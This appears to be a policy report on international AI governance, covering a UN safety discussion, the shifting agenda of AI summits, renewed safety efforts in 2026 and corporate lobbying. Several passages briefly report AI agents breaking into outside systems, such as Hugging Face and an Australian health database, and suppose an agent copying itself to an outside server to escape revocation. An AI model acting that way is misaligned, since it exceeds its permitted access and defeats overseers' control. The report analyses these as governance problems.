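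### The discussion on safety

The discussion on safe, secure and trustworthy AI lasted almost three hours on the morning of 7 July. Its opening was mostly about interoperability, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. A facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization compared AI rules to electrical plugs, where countries keep their own sockets and travellers carry adapters. The moderator first asked the panel which existing laws, policies and technical standards could serve as a common foundation.

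Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, described a comparison between the G7's Hiroshima framework and a framework for advanced AI models from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The officials who made the comparison found far more similarities than gaps, and attributed many of the gaps to social or cultural differences.

Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys said his company had tried to build an AI model that would match requirements across different sets of rules. The attempt failed because the same word stood for different duties. Under an ISO standard, he said, "transparency" means that a company must be able to explain its model, while under the EU's AI Act it means that the company must have logs and other evidence. He concluded that experts would have to match the rules one control at a time.

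Rules on loss of control would run into the same difficulty, since scientists themselves use both strict and loose definitions of it.

Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired the discussion, linked safety to capacity, arguing that the countries and companies with the most computing power also have the most influence over which risks get measured, which benchmarks count and which languages the tests cover. She wanted countries to work before the 2027 meeting on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages.

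For AI agents, she also asked for verifiable identities, a record of who had delegated what, and "effective revocation", which means being able to take away an agent's permissions. Revocation comes close to what safety researchers worry about. It would help against an agent that malfunctions inside a company's own systems, but an agent that had copied itself to an outside server might no longer need the permissions people could revoke.

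Rebecca Finlay, the other co-chair, dealt with severe risks more directly. She recalled that Guterres had asked the day before for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. She said the most severe risks and the most vulnerable groups, such as children, required precautionary action on the advice of independent experts, but she did not specify what action. Her most detailed proposals were for stronger independent evidence, more disclosure by companies and a shared baseline the public could use to measure progress.

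Amandeep Singh Gill gave the best argument for discussing safety and interoperability together. If countries have very different rules, developers can move their work to wherever oversight is weakest. He suggested connecting countries' regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision, so that regulators could share evidence before a system reached the wider public.

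His argument holds only if the common rules are strong, because two countries' rules can be interoperable even if both let developers release anything they like. Compatible rules would stop developers from seeking out countries with weaker oversight, but delegates would still have to decide how strict the oversight should be. CCIA and the supporters of red lines disagree about that.

Safety also came up under other headings. eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes online trade in developing countries, reported that these countries need help with evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting. It quoted Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, a research studio in Goa, who called the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides". A government official who ticked only capacity-building might have meant this kind of help.

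### What the co-chairs reported

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which the co-chairs saw convergence:

1. AI can do much for sustainable development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
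2. Countries remain divided by differences in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, and closing these gaps will take investment and cooperation.
3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so countries need to cooperate on inclusive and interoperable approaches.

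The first two points both include capacity-building, the governments' first choice, and the fourth includes interoperability. The list covers safety only as "risks" in general and as harm to children. It does not mention frontier AI, loss of control or tests before release.

This does not mean that nobody raised them. Finlay and Gill both spoke about frontier systems or autonomous agents, and an 18-page summary has room for much more than its four main conclusions. Civil society groups had also given the co-chairs their own account of the discussions and the gaps, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*. The list is evidence of where the co-chairs thought opinions were converging, not of everything people considered important.

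One likely reason for the omission is that countries that build frontier models could object to any sentence about limiting those models. Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation writes that the UN's universal membership gives the AI Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every member will accept.

The consultation suggests another reason, which is that child protection is much more specific than "safety". Respondents may tick "safety" because they want reliable products, respect for human rights or control over autonomous agents, so the theme can top a ranking without their agreeing on a single proposal. With child protection, everyone can picture the harm, hardly anyone will defend it, and governments already have laws and agencies that deal with it.

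These explanations would call for different responses. If powerful states' objections are the obstacle, better drafting will not overcome them, and supporters of limits may do better with a smaller group of willing countries. If the problem is that "safety" means too many things, supporters could make progress at the UN by asking for something concrete, such as an agreed form for reporting incidents in which an AI agent escapes its restrictions. Countries without frontier developers would have good reason to support that, because such an agent could end up in their networks.

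The next opportunity is the second AI Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the United Nations, the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as its co-chairs on 16 October. The co-chairs are supposed to go further than their predecessors and work towards common understandings on priorities for international AI governance. The meeting is back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals, so many delegates will probably already be thinking about development.

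## Why did safety shrink on the agenda of the AI summits, and has it returned?

Safety shrank on the agenda mainly because France, which hosted the 2025 summit, wanted a broader meeting with more room for investment, and because a new American government then declined to discuss safety. Heads of government took it up again after AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. They have promised more testing and information sharing but have not agreed on limits to what developers may build or release.

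### Two accounts of agenda-setting

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why the American government takes up some problems and ignores others. He found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. People come to see a situation as a problem, often after a disaster. Specialists work out proposals, sometimes years before anyone wants them. Elections, changes of staff and shifts in public mood alter what politicians are willing to do. An issue rises on the agenda when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window and thought most windows close quickly.

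*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) argued that researchers who study only decisions overlook part of how power works, because a group also has power if it can keep an issue from coming up for a decision. For example, a committee chair who never schedules a complaint doesn't have to win a vote on it.

It is hard to prove that someone used power to keep a topic off an agenda, since most topics are missing from a meeting because nobody thought of them. Good evidence would show that someone wanted to raise the topic and that someone else could keep it out and did. Both accounts can be true of the same summit.

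### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Four countries have hosted the main AI summits since 2023. South Korea co-hosted its summit with Britain, and India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own.

| Summit | What the host wanted | Themes | Who signed | Frontier risk in the main texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Shared understanding of the dangers of frontier AI | Misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, effects on society | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
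| Seoul, May 2024 | Firmer commitments from governments and companies | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers); 16 companies (separate commitments) | Ministers named AI that evades human oversight; companies promised risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, and AI in the public interest | Public interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, but not the US or UK | Safety as one aim among several; no account of catastrophic risk |
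| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI and its benefits for development | Seven, including skills, inclusion, science, computing resources and trustworthy AI | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | Security as a basis for trust, with voluntary measures by industry |

Kingdon's account fits Bletchley well. ChatGPT had shown the public how fast AI was improving, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Specialists had already proposed that governments test the most capable models themselves. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to lead on the subject.

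The British government deliberately kept the scope of the Bletchley summit narrow. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk who attended the Paris summit, explains in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025) that Bletchley complemented work on a much wider set of issues at the UN, the OECD and the G20. Its organisers wanted to strengthen the science of frontier AI risk, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*. They also wanted companies to present their safety plans to one another and to governments, and rival states to start cooperating on dangers that cross borders.

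In Seoul, the 16 companies went further than any government had by promising to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies came from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. One was from China, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement.

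However, the agenda had already begun to widen in Seoul, where Britain was still a co-host and innovation and inclusivity joined safety as official themes. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) treats Seoul as a precedent for discussing the opportunities of advanced AI alongside its risks.

Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo shortly before the Paris summit, for officials planning later ones, and they already worried that the series would lose its focus. No other forum dealt specifically with the most capable systems. If the summits took on general problems such as misinformation, they argued, the organizers would have to bring in many more technology companies and could get caught up in unrelated disputes, such as those over social media regulation.

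They proposed splitting the meeting into two tracks. Countries with advanced AI industries and the leading developers would work on the governance of advanced AI in one track, and a larger group of countries would discuss AI in the public interest in the other. The previous, current and next hosts would plan the agenda together, so that a new host could not easily drop what the last one had started.

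France instead organised an "AI Action Summit" with five themes. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion investment fund.

Several organisations had come to present new security threats and the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, they ended up presenting them in hotels around Paris, and the *International AI Safety Report* was discussed in a back room. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

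This is fairly good evidence for Bachrach and Baratz's account. People had prepared material on safety, a previous summit had asked for some of it, and the organisers controlled the programme and the rooms. The organisers may have been promoting topics they cared about more, without intending to suppress safety, but the result was much the same for anyone trying to discuss it with ministers.

A year later in New Delhi, trustworthy AI was one of seven themes, and much of the discussion of extreme risk happened at side events. AI Safety Connect, which runs meetings on frontier AI safety alongside the summits, held a full day of panels and closed-door talks. At another of its sessions, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said that "occasionally we should slow down", and even pause to test and audit AI systems. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety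 Coordination* (2026), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wanted developers to slow the race to superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

The New Delhi summit is weaker evidence of exclusion than the Paris summit. The head of the OECD and ministers from Singapore and Malaysia could discuss frontier risk in public during the summit week, but their concerns had little effect on the text that governments endorsed at the end.

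### Why the US and Britain refused to sign in Paris

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, but Britain's stated reasons suggest it wanted the text to say more about at least some of AI's dangers. The British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. Britain also had good reason to stay close to the new administration in Washington, so its public explanation may be incomplete.

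Vice President JD Vance told delegates in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and criticised countries that wanted burdensome regulations. He offered the United States as the partner of choice for countries that wanted to develop AI quickly. The reason for the American refusal is less clear. Ó hÉigeartaigh could report only widespread speculation that it was partly about language on diversity and inclusivity.

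According to his account, the Times also reported that the Americans had set a condition beforehand that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impacts of AI or the United Nations. If the report is accurate, the US government clearly tried to keep topics off the agenda, but two of the three had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The published statement discussed the environment and the UN, so France did not accept all the American demands. The statement left out existential risk, but the organisers had shown little interest in that anyway.

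The number of signatures is a misleading measure of support for AI safety. China signed the declaration in Paris and the United States signed the one in New Delhi, but neither had to agree to restrict frontier AI. Governments can agree more easily on a declaration once negotiators have removed anything that would require them to give something up.

### The institutes that dropped "safety" from their names

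On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The American institute changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It remained the government's main contact for companies that volunteer their models for testing, and continued to study cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also took on new work, including evaluating foreign AI systems for security flaws and opposing foreign rules that the administration considered too burdensome for American companies.

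The institutes' international network also changed its name in December 2025. It had started a year earlier as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes work its members can still do together whatever their governments think of regulation.

These changes narrowed the idea of safety, but they didn't end work on catastrophic risk. The British institute dropped bias but kept weapons and cyberattacks, which most safety researchers would have ranked above it. "Security" fits deliberate misuse better than loss of control, where there may be no attacker, but the institute still launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025.

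The American change was greater because it altered the purpose of the work. An official whose job includes defending companies from foreign regulation has a reason to avoid findings that would justify such regulation. This gives other governments more reason to want their own tests, though it does not mean the American tests are biased.

### Which explanations fit

The change of host is the best explanation for the programme in Paris. The series had no permanent secretariat and no agreed mandate, so each host could largely decide what its summit was about. Velasco and colleagues also point out that the first hosts had expertise in advanced AI safety that later hosts might lack. Donald Trump's government cannot have pushed safety off the agenda, because France had chosen the new name and themes in 2024, before Trump won the election.

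The change of government in Washington better explains what happened next. Under President Joe Biden, the United States signed the declarations at Bletchley and in Seoul and set up its own safety institute. Under Trump, it refused to sign in Paris and gave the institute a new purpose. A new government does not always have this effect. After Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, its technology secretary still said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

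Competition between states probably made both shifts easier. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and European leaders arrived in Paris worried about falling behind. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone lists possible reasons for the shift, including a stronger sense of competition, changes of government, and priorities that seemed more urgent. Competition may make it harder to agree on limits, but it does not determine whether leaders discuss them, since governments were already competing over AI in 2023 and still were in late 2026, when safety rose on the agenda again.

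The summit records contain little information about company pressure, most of which would have happened in private. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments brought their safety frameworks to Paris, so they were at least willing to talk about risk.

Developing countries had good reasons to want a wider agenda, since a summit about frontier models offers little to a government that has no frontier developers. Their demands explain why topics such as access to computing power were added, but not why safety shrank on the agenda, because a summit can cover both. Developing countries also do not generally oppose work on safety. Malaysia used its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN to set up a regional AI safety network, and its minister said in New Delhi that standards without enforcement would only be "strong on paper", according to Digital Watch.

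Some officials sincerely doubted the evidence for catastrophic risk, which in early 2025 came largely from laboratory tests and forecasts. If those doubts had been the main reason safety shrank on the agenda, delegates in Paris would probably have spent more time on harms that nobody disputes. But Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of current harms was muted too, which suggests that enthusiasm for growth mattered more than doubts about catastrophic risk. He is a committed participant in this debate, and others in Paris may have heard more about current harms than he did.

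### The return of safety in 2026

The AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave governments a concrete problem to discuss. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed another incident, in which an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Leaders mentioned AI in 128 of 194 speeches at that month's General Assembly, compared with five speeches four years earlier. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 135 leaders, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Both counts show a large rise, but in each, a leader who asks for more data centres counts the same as one who fears losing control of AI.

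The other two conditions in Kingdon's account were also met. Specialists had spent years working on methods for testing models and reporting incidents. Politics had become more favorable too, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves asking for a slower pace. While governments were still uninterested, Whittlestone had advised her colleagues to prepare regulations that were not yet politically possible, so the proposals would be ready after a serious incident or a startling new capability.

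#### The Security Council

As president of the UN Security Council, France called a ministerial briefing on frontier AI for 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, addressed the meeting (Associated Press's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (2026)). UN Secretary-General Guterres warned members against "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026)).

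The UN Security Council deals with international peace and security, so France had to show that AI belonged on its agenda. It argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons more widely available. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States can veto Council resolutions, so the Council cannot adopt binding measures on AI while Washington holds that position.

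Still, by September 2026 the American government was willing to discuss the dangers of AI, as long as the discussion did not lead to international rules. A year and a half earlier, its vice president had declined to talk about AI safety at all.

#### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The statements match closely, except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while Beijing uses "AI".

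A channel like this could help in a case that the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If an American company's AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure during a test, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and it is currently unclear how Washington could convince it otherwise. But the channel can only work if the two governments agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. An investor the newspaper quotes asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify.

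On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the talks to cover evaluating advanced models before release and preserving human control. Safety researchers work on both topics, though the administration he represented had dropped "safety" from the name of its institute. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

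Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, and they also had trade, Iran and energy to discuss (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A working incident channel would be much less ambitious but could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

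#### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to deal with risks, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

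The list of signatories suggests that the accord will not slow anyone down much. According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had asked for slower development that month, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, wanted investment and fast development to continue. Yet all of their companies could accept the same text. The accord's usefulness will depend largely on whether the auditors can publish their findings or delay a release.

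#### The Paris Call

Macron brought about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers together on 9 November, mostly by video. The meeting ended with a declaration, which Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents as an effort to make advanced AI safe, useful and widely available. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes the main commitments:

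- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.
- They will publish test results that are not sensitive in a standard format, in one public repository.
- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents.
- Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and have a way to shut the models down.
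- Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage.

Macron had also hosted the February 2025 summit, where extreme risk was on the margins of the agenda, so a change of host cannot explain why it was at the centre in November 2026. The incidents in between probably explain the shift, along with the developers' own warnings, as one would expect from Kingdon's account.

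The French government had not given up its older aims, however. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on Government.nl, the signatories say they want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". This reasoning is close to that of the business-led bodies, although the tests the signatories propose go much further into catastrophic risk.

According to *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, only six states signed at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but were not on that list, and Bessent attended for the United States. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

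The signatories of the declaration included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The French government's announcement contained no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

In one respect the companies promised more in Seoul in 2024, when they agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. The commitments that ABC Color lists would let the public learn more about a dangerous model, but they do not include a promise to abandon it. Macron has since suggested that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market. If a large market such as the EU adopted that condition, the declaration would gain the force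 it now lacks.

#### The summit in Barbados

Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Their starting point was the gap between the risks and most countries' ability to deal with them. Gill said that high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. If an AI agent broke into a bank's systems in a low-income country, there might be nobody trained to stop it.

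Xinhua reported that participants at the summit wanted support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and that they also discussed access to AI and proposed regional pools of the specialised chips it needs. The summit is good evidence that a government from the Global South can put safety first without giving up its demand for AI capacity.

Mottley made the most concrete proposal for a small country. She wants her government to buy an AI system only if it gets a switch to turn the system off. She also thinks an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados (Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*). A government can write the switch into a contract without waiting for a treaty, though a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get it. The switch would not stop agents that the government never bought.

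Gill describes the multilateral framework that Guterres asked for in Bridgetown as a structure that would help countries build their own safety institutions. It would not be a treaty. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military AI out of the discussions. The final call contained no firm promises of money. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, although the United States was due to send a senior diplomat and Chinese experts were expected.

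Other governments are building coalitions instead. By November, 32 states and the European Commission supported a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models, apparently the statement that 22 leaders had signed in September. Reich (2026) noted in *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* that critics had warned at the time that it was a sham solution. Adding supporters does not address that criticism unless the states with frontier developers join.

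Bachrach and Baratz's account applies here only in part. The United States openly objects to international rules, which is ordinary political opposition. But when organisers plan a summit without a negotiated text, perhaps because they know it would fail, no government has to vote against a limit on frontier AI, and the public never learns which governments would have accepted one.

### The next summit

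Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It is mainly inviting the ministers responsible for AI, not heads of government. In August 2026 the Swiss government put the physicist Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, in charge and planned a budget of nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

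The Swiss government's original plan looks more like the Paris and New Delhi summits than the Bletchley one. The government chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a source of innovation and prosperity, and the conditions for developing it responsibly. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, wants to present Switzerland as a place for research and business, and favours minimal regulation.

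Members of all six parliamentary groups objected in October. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that they want the government to put global risks at the centre of the summit and work towards verifiable results. Their motions would instruct the government to seek internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, along with independent evaluation and verification.

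In November the government said it was willing to accept these motions, without giving a reason (cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*). It rejected a separate motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared that motion's concern (Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026)). The National Council, the lower house of parliament, still has to vote on the motions the government is willing to accept, and they will bind the government only if the upper house adopts them too. Even then, the American delegation could refuse to discuss minimum standards in Geneva.

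## How do companies and funders influence what governments discuss?

Companies influence AI policy by lobbying and by supplying the facts, staff and definitions that officials work with. Foundations that fund AI safety work use some of the same methods. Public records show fairly well who has access to officials, but it is much harder to prove that access changed a decision, and harder still to prove that the change served a company at the public's expense.

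### Access, influence and capture

A company has access if it can put its case to officials. Registers of meetings, lobbying disclosures and lists of committee members are enough to prove that. It has influence if officials then decide something they would not otherwise have decided. Evidence of influence has to come from a comparison, such as one between drafts of a law from before and after a meeting, or one with a similar decision in which the company took no part.

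Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a good law that companies helped to write is not capture. Anyone who alleges capture has to prove that industry influenced the outcome and also defend a view of the public interest, which people disagree about. The experts interviewed for the paper named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty.

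The economist George Stigler, who developed the classic theory in 1971, was mainly concerned with established companies that want strict rules to keep competitors out. Later writers extended it to companies that obtain weak rules or none. Most of the experts feared weak rules for AI. Only three discussed effects on competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered because a training run costs a billion dollars.

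### What policy experts saw in 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think tank employees and grantmakers. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of channels and asked which mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
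| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Paying for university research centres |
| Information management | 9 | Keeping a model's training data secret |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to well-known executives and engineers |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Shaping press coverage |
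| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising to support sympathetic candidates |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending an agency more comments than it can assess |

The counts show which channels experts considered important but don't measure how well each one works. They also come from a time when the United States had almost no rules on general-purpose AI for companies to capture. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had.

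A company can set an agenda without asking officials for anything. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, gave lawmakers a ready-made example of what AI regulation might look like. Several interviewees worried that such voluntary policies would become the starting point for legislation, which has since happened in a few jurisdictions. Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful.

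Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, sorted the ways companies can capture regulation into 27 mechanisms. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles from the time of the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency, but they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their count includes tactics whether or not any policy changed as a result. The count is good evidence of which arguments companies and governments use in public, but it provides little evidence of whether those arguments worked.

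### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the first quarter of 2026 they earned more than $53 million, 36% more than a year earlier, and over 100 organisations hired lobbyists for the first time, as Oprysko (2026) reported in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*.

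Spending is clearly rising, but the two figures are inconsistent. A 36% rise implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, yet Bloomberg Government called $37.2 million in the fourth quarter of that year a record. Its analysts must have changed what they counted.

Companies' own filings are more precise, although they cover lobbying on every subject. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a quarterly record for each (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Anthropic had spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six leading companies early in 2026, more than one for every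 two members of Congress.

The lobbying filings list the subjects a company raised, but not the position it took. They therefore do not support the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic, which publicly favours stricter rules, lobbied on AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that declared spending does not prove that any public decision changed.

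OpenAI, for example, lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Safety researchers might welcome this, since developers could then warn one another about a dangerous flaw or agree to delay a release without breaking competition law. But a loosely worded exemption could also help them coordinate against their customers or smaller rivals. It is impossible to tell whether OpenAI wanted a narrow or a loose exemption without reading the text it proposed.

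The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. The estimate covers all digital policy, not just AI. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that industry accounted for 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023. These figures measure access, not what the companies asked for.

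Answers to public consultations are more informative about that. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 responses from organisations in the EU to the Commission's 2020 consultation on what became the AI Act. On scales from 1 to 5, respondents rated their concerns about AI, such as discrimination or danger to safety, and the importance of mandatory requirements, such as human oversight.

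| Group | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than the other groups and wanted looser rules, but on average they still called mandatory requirements important. The gap between businesses and the other groups was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. Technology companies wanted rules about as strict as other businesses did.

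Tallberg and colleagues measured the preferences organisations stated, not their influence. Stated preferences can also differ from what a company lobbies for. Tallberg and colleagues cite press reports that Sam Altman urged American senators to regulate AI in May 2023, and that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken its rules, which Time reported that June.

### Technical information

Officials often know too little about AI to write rules for it, so they ask experts for help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives this as a central reason why AI regulation is vulnerable to capture, since the leading experts work for companies with a stake in the rules.

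*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture the flow of information to regulators. The study used language models to extract every source cited in 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

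This result is reassuring about one public channel, but it doesn't cover private meetings. Tran and colleagues also measured evidence by counting citations, so a company that described its own unpublished tests without citing anything would appear to have offered none.

Companies may benefit more from withholding information, because officials cannot put a failed safety test on an agenda if they don't know about it. In nine of the 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues heard concerns about how companies manage information, for example that OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The UN's scientific panel also complained that companies disclose too little about the results of safety tests.

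Even a regulator's reply to a comment is weak evidence of influence. Love studied 854 American rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, according to Tran and colleagues. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to protect the rule from a legal challenge.

### Seats on standards committees

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management and human oversight, among other things, but leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows the official European standards can presume it complies with the law. The European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and they set up a joint committee called JTC 21.

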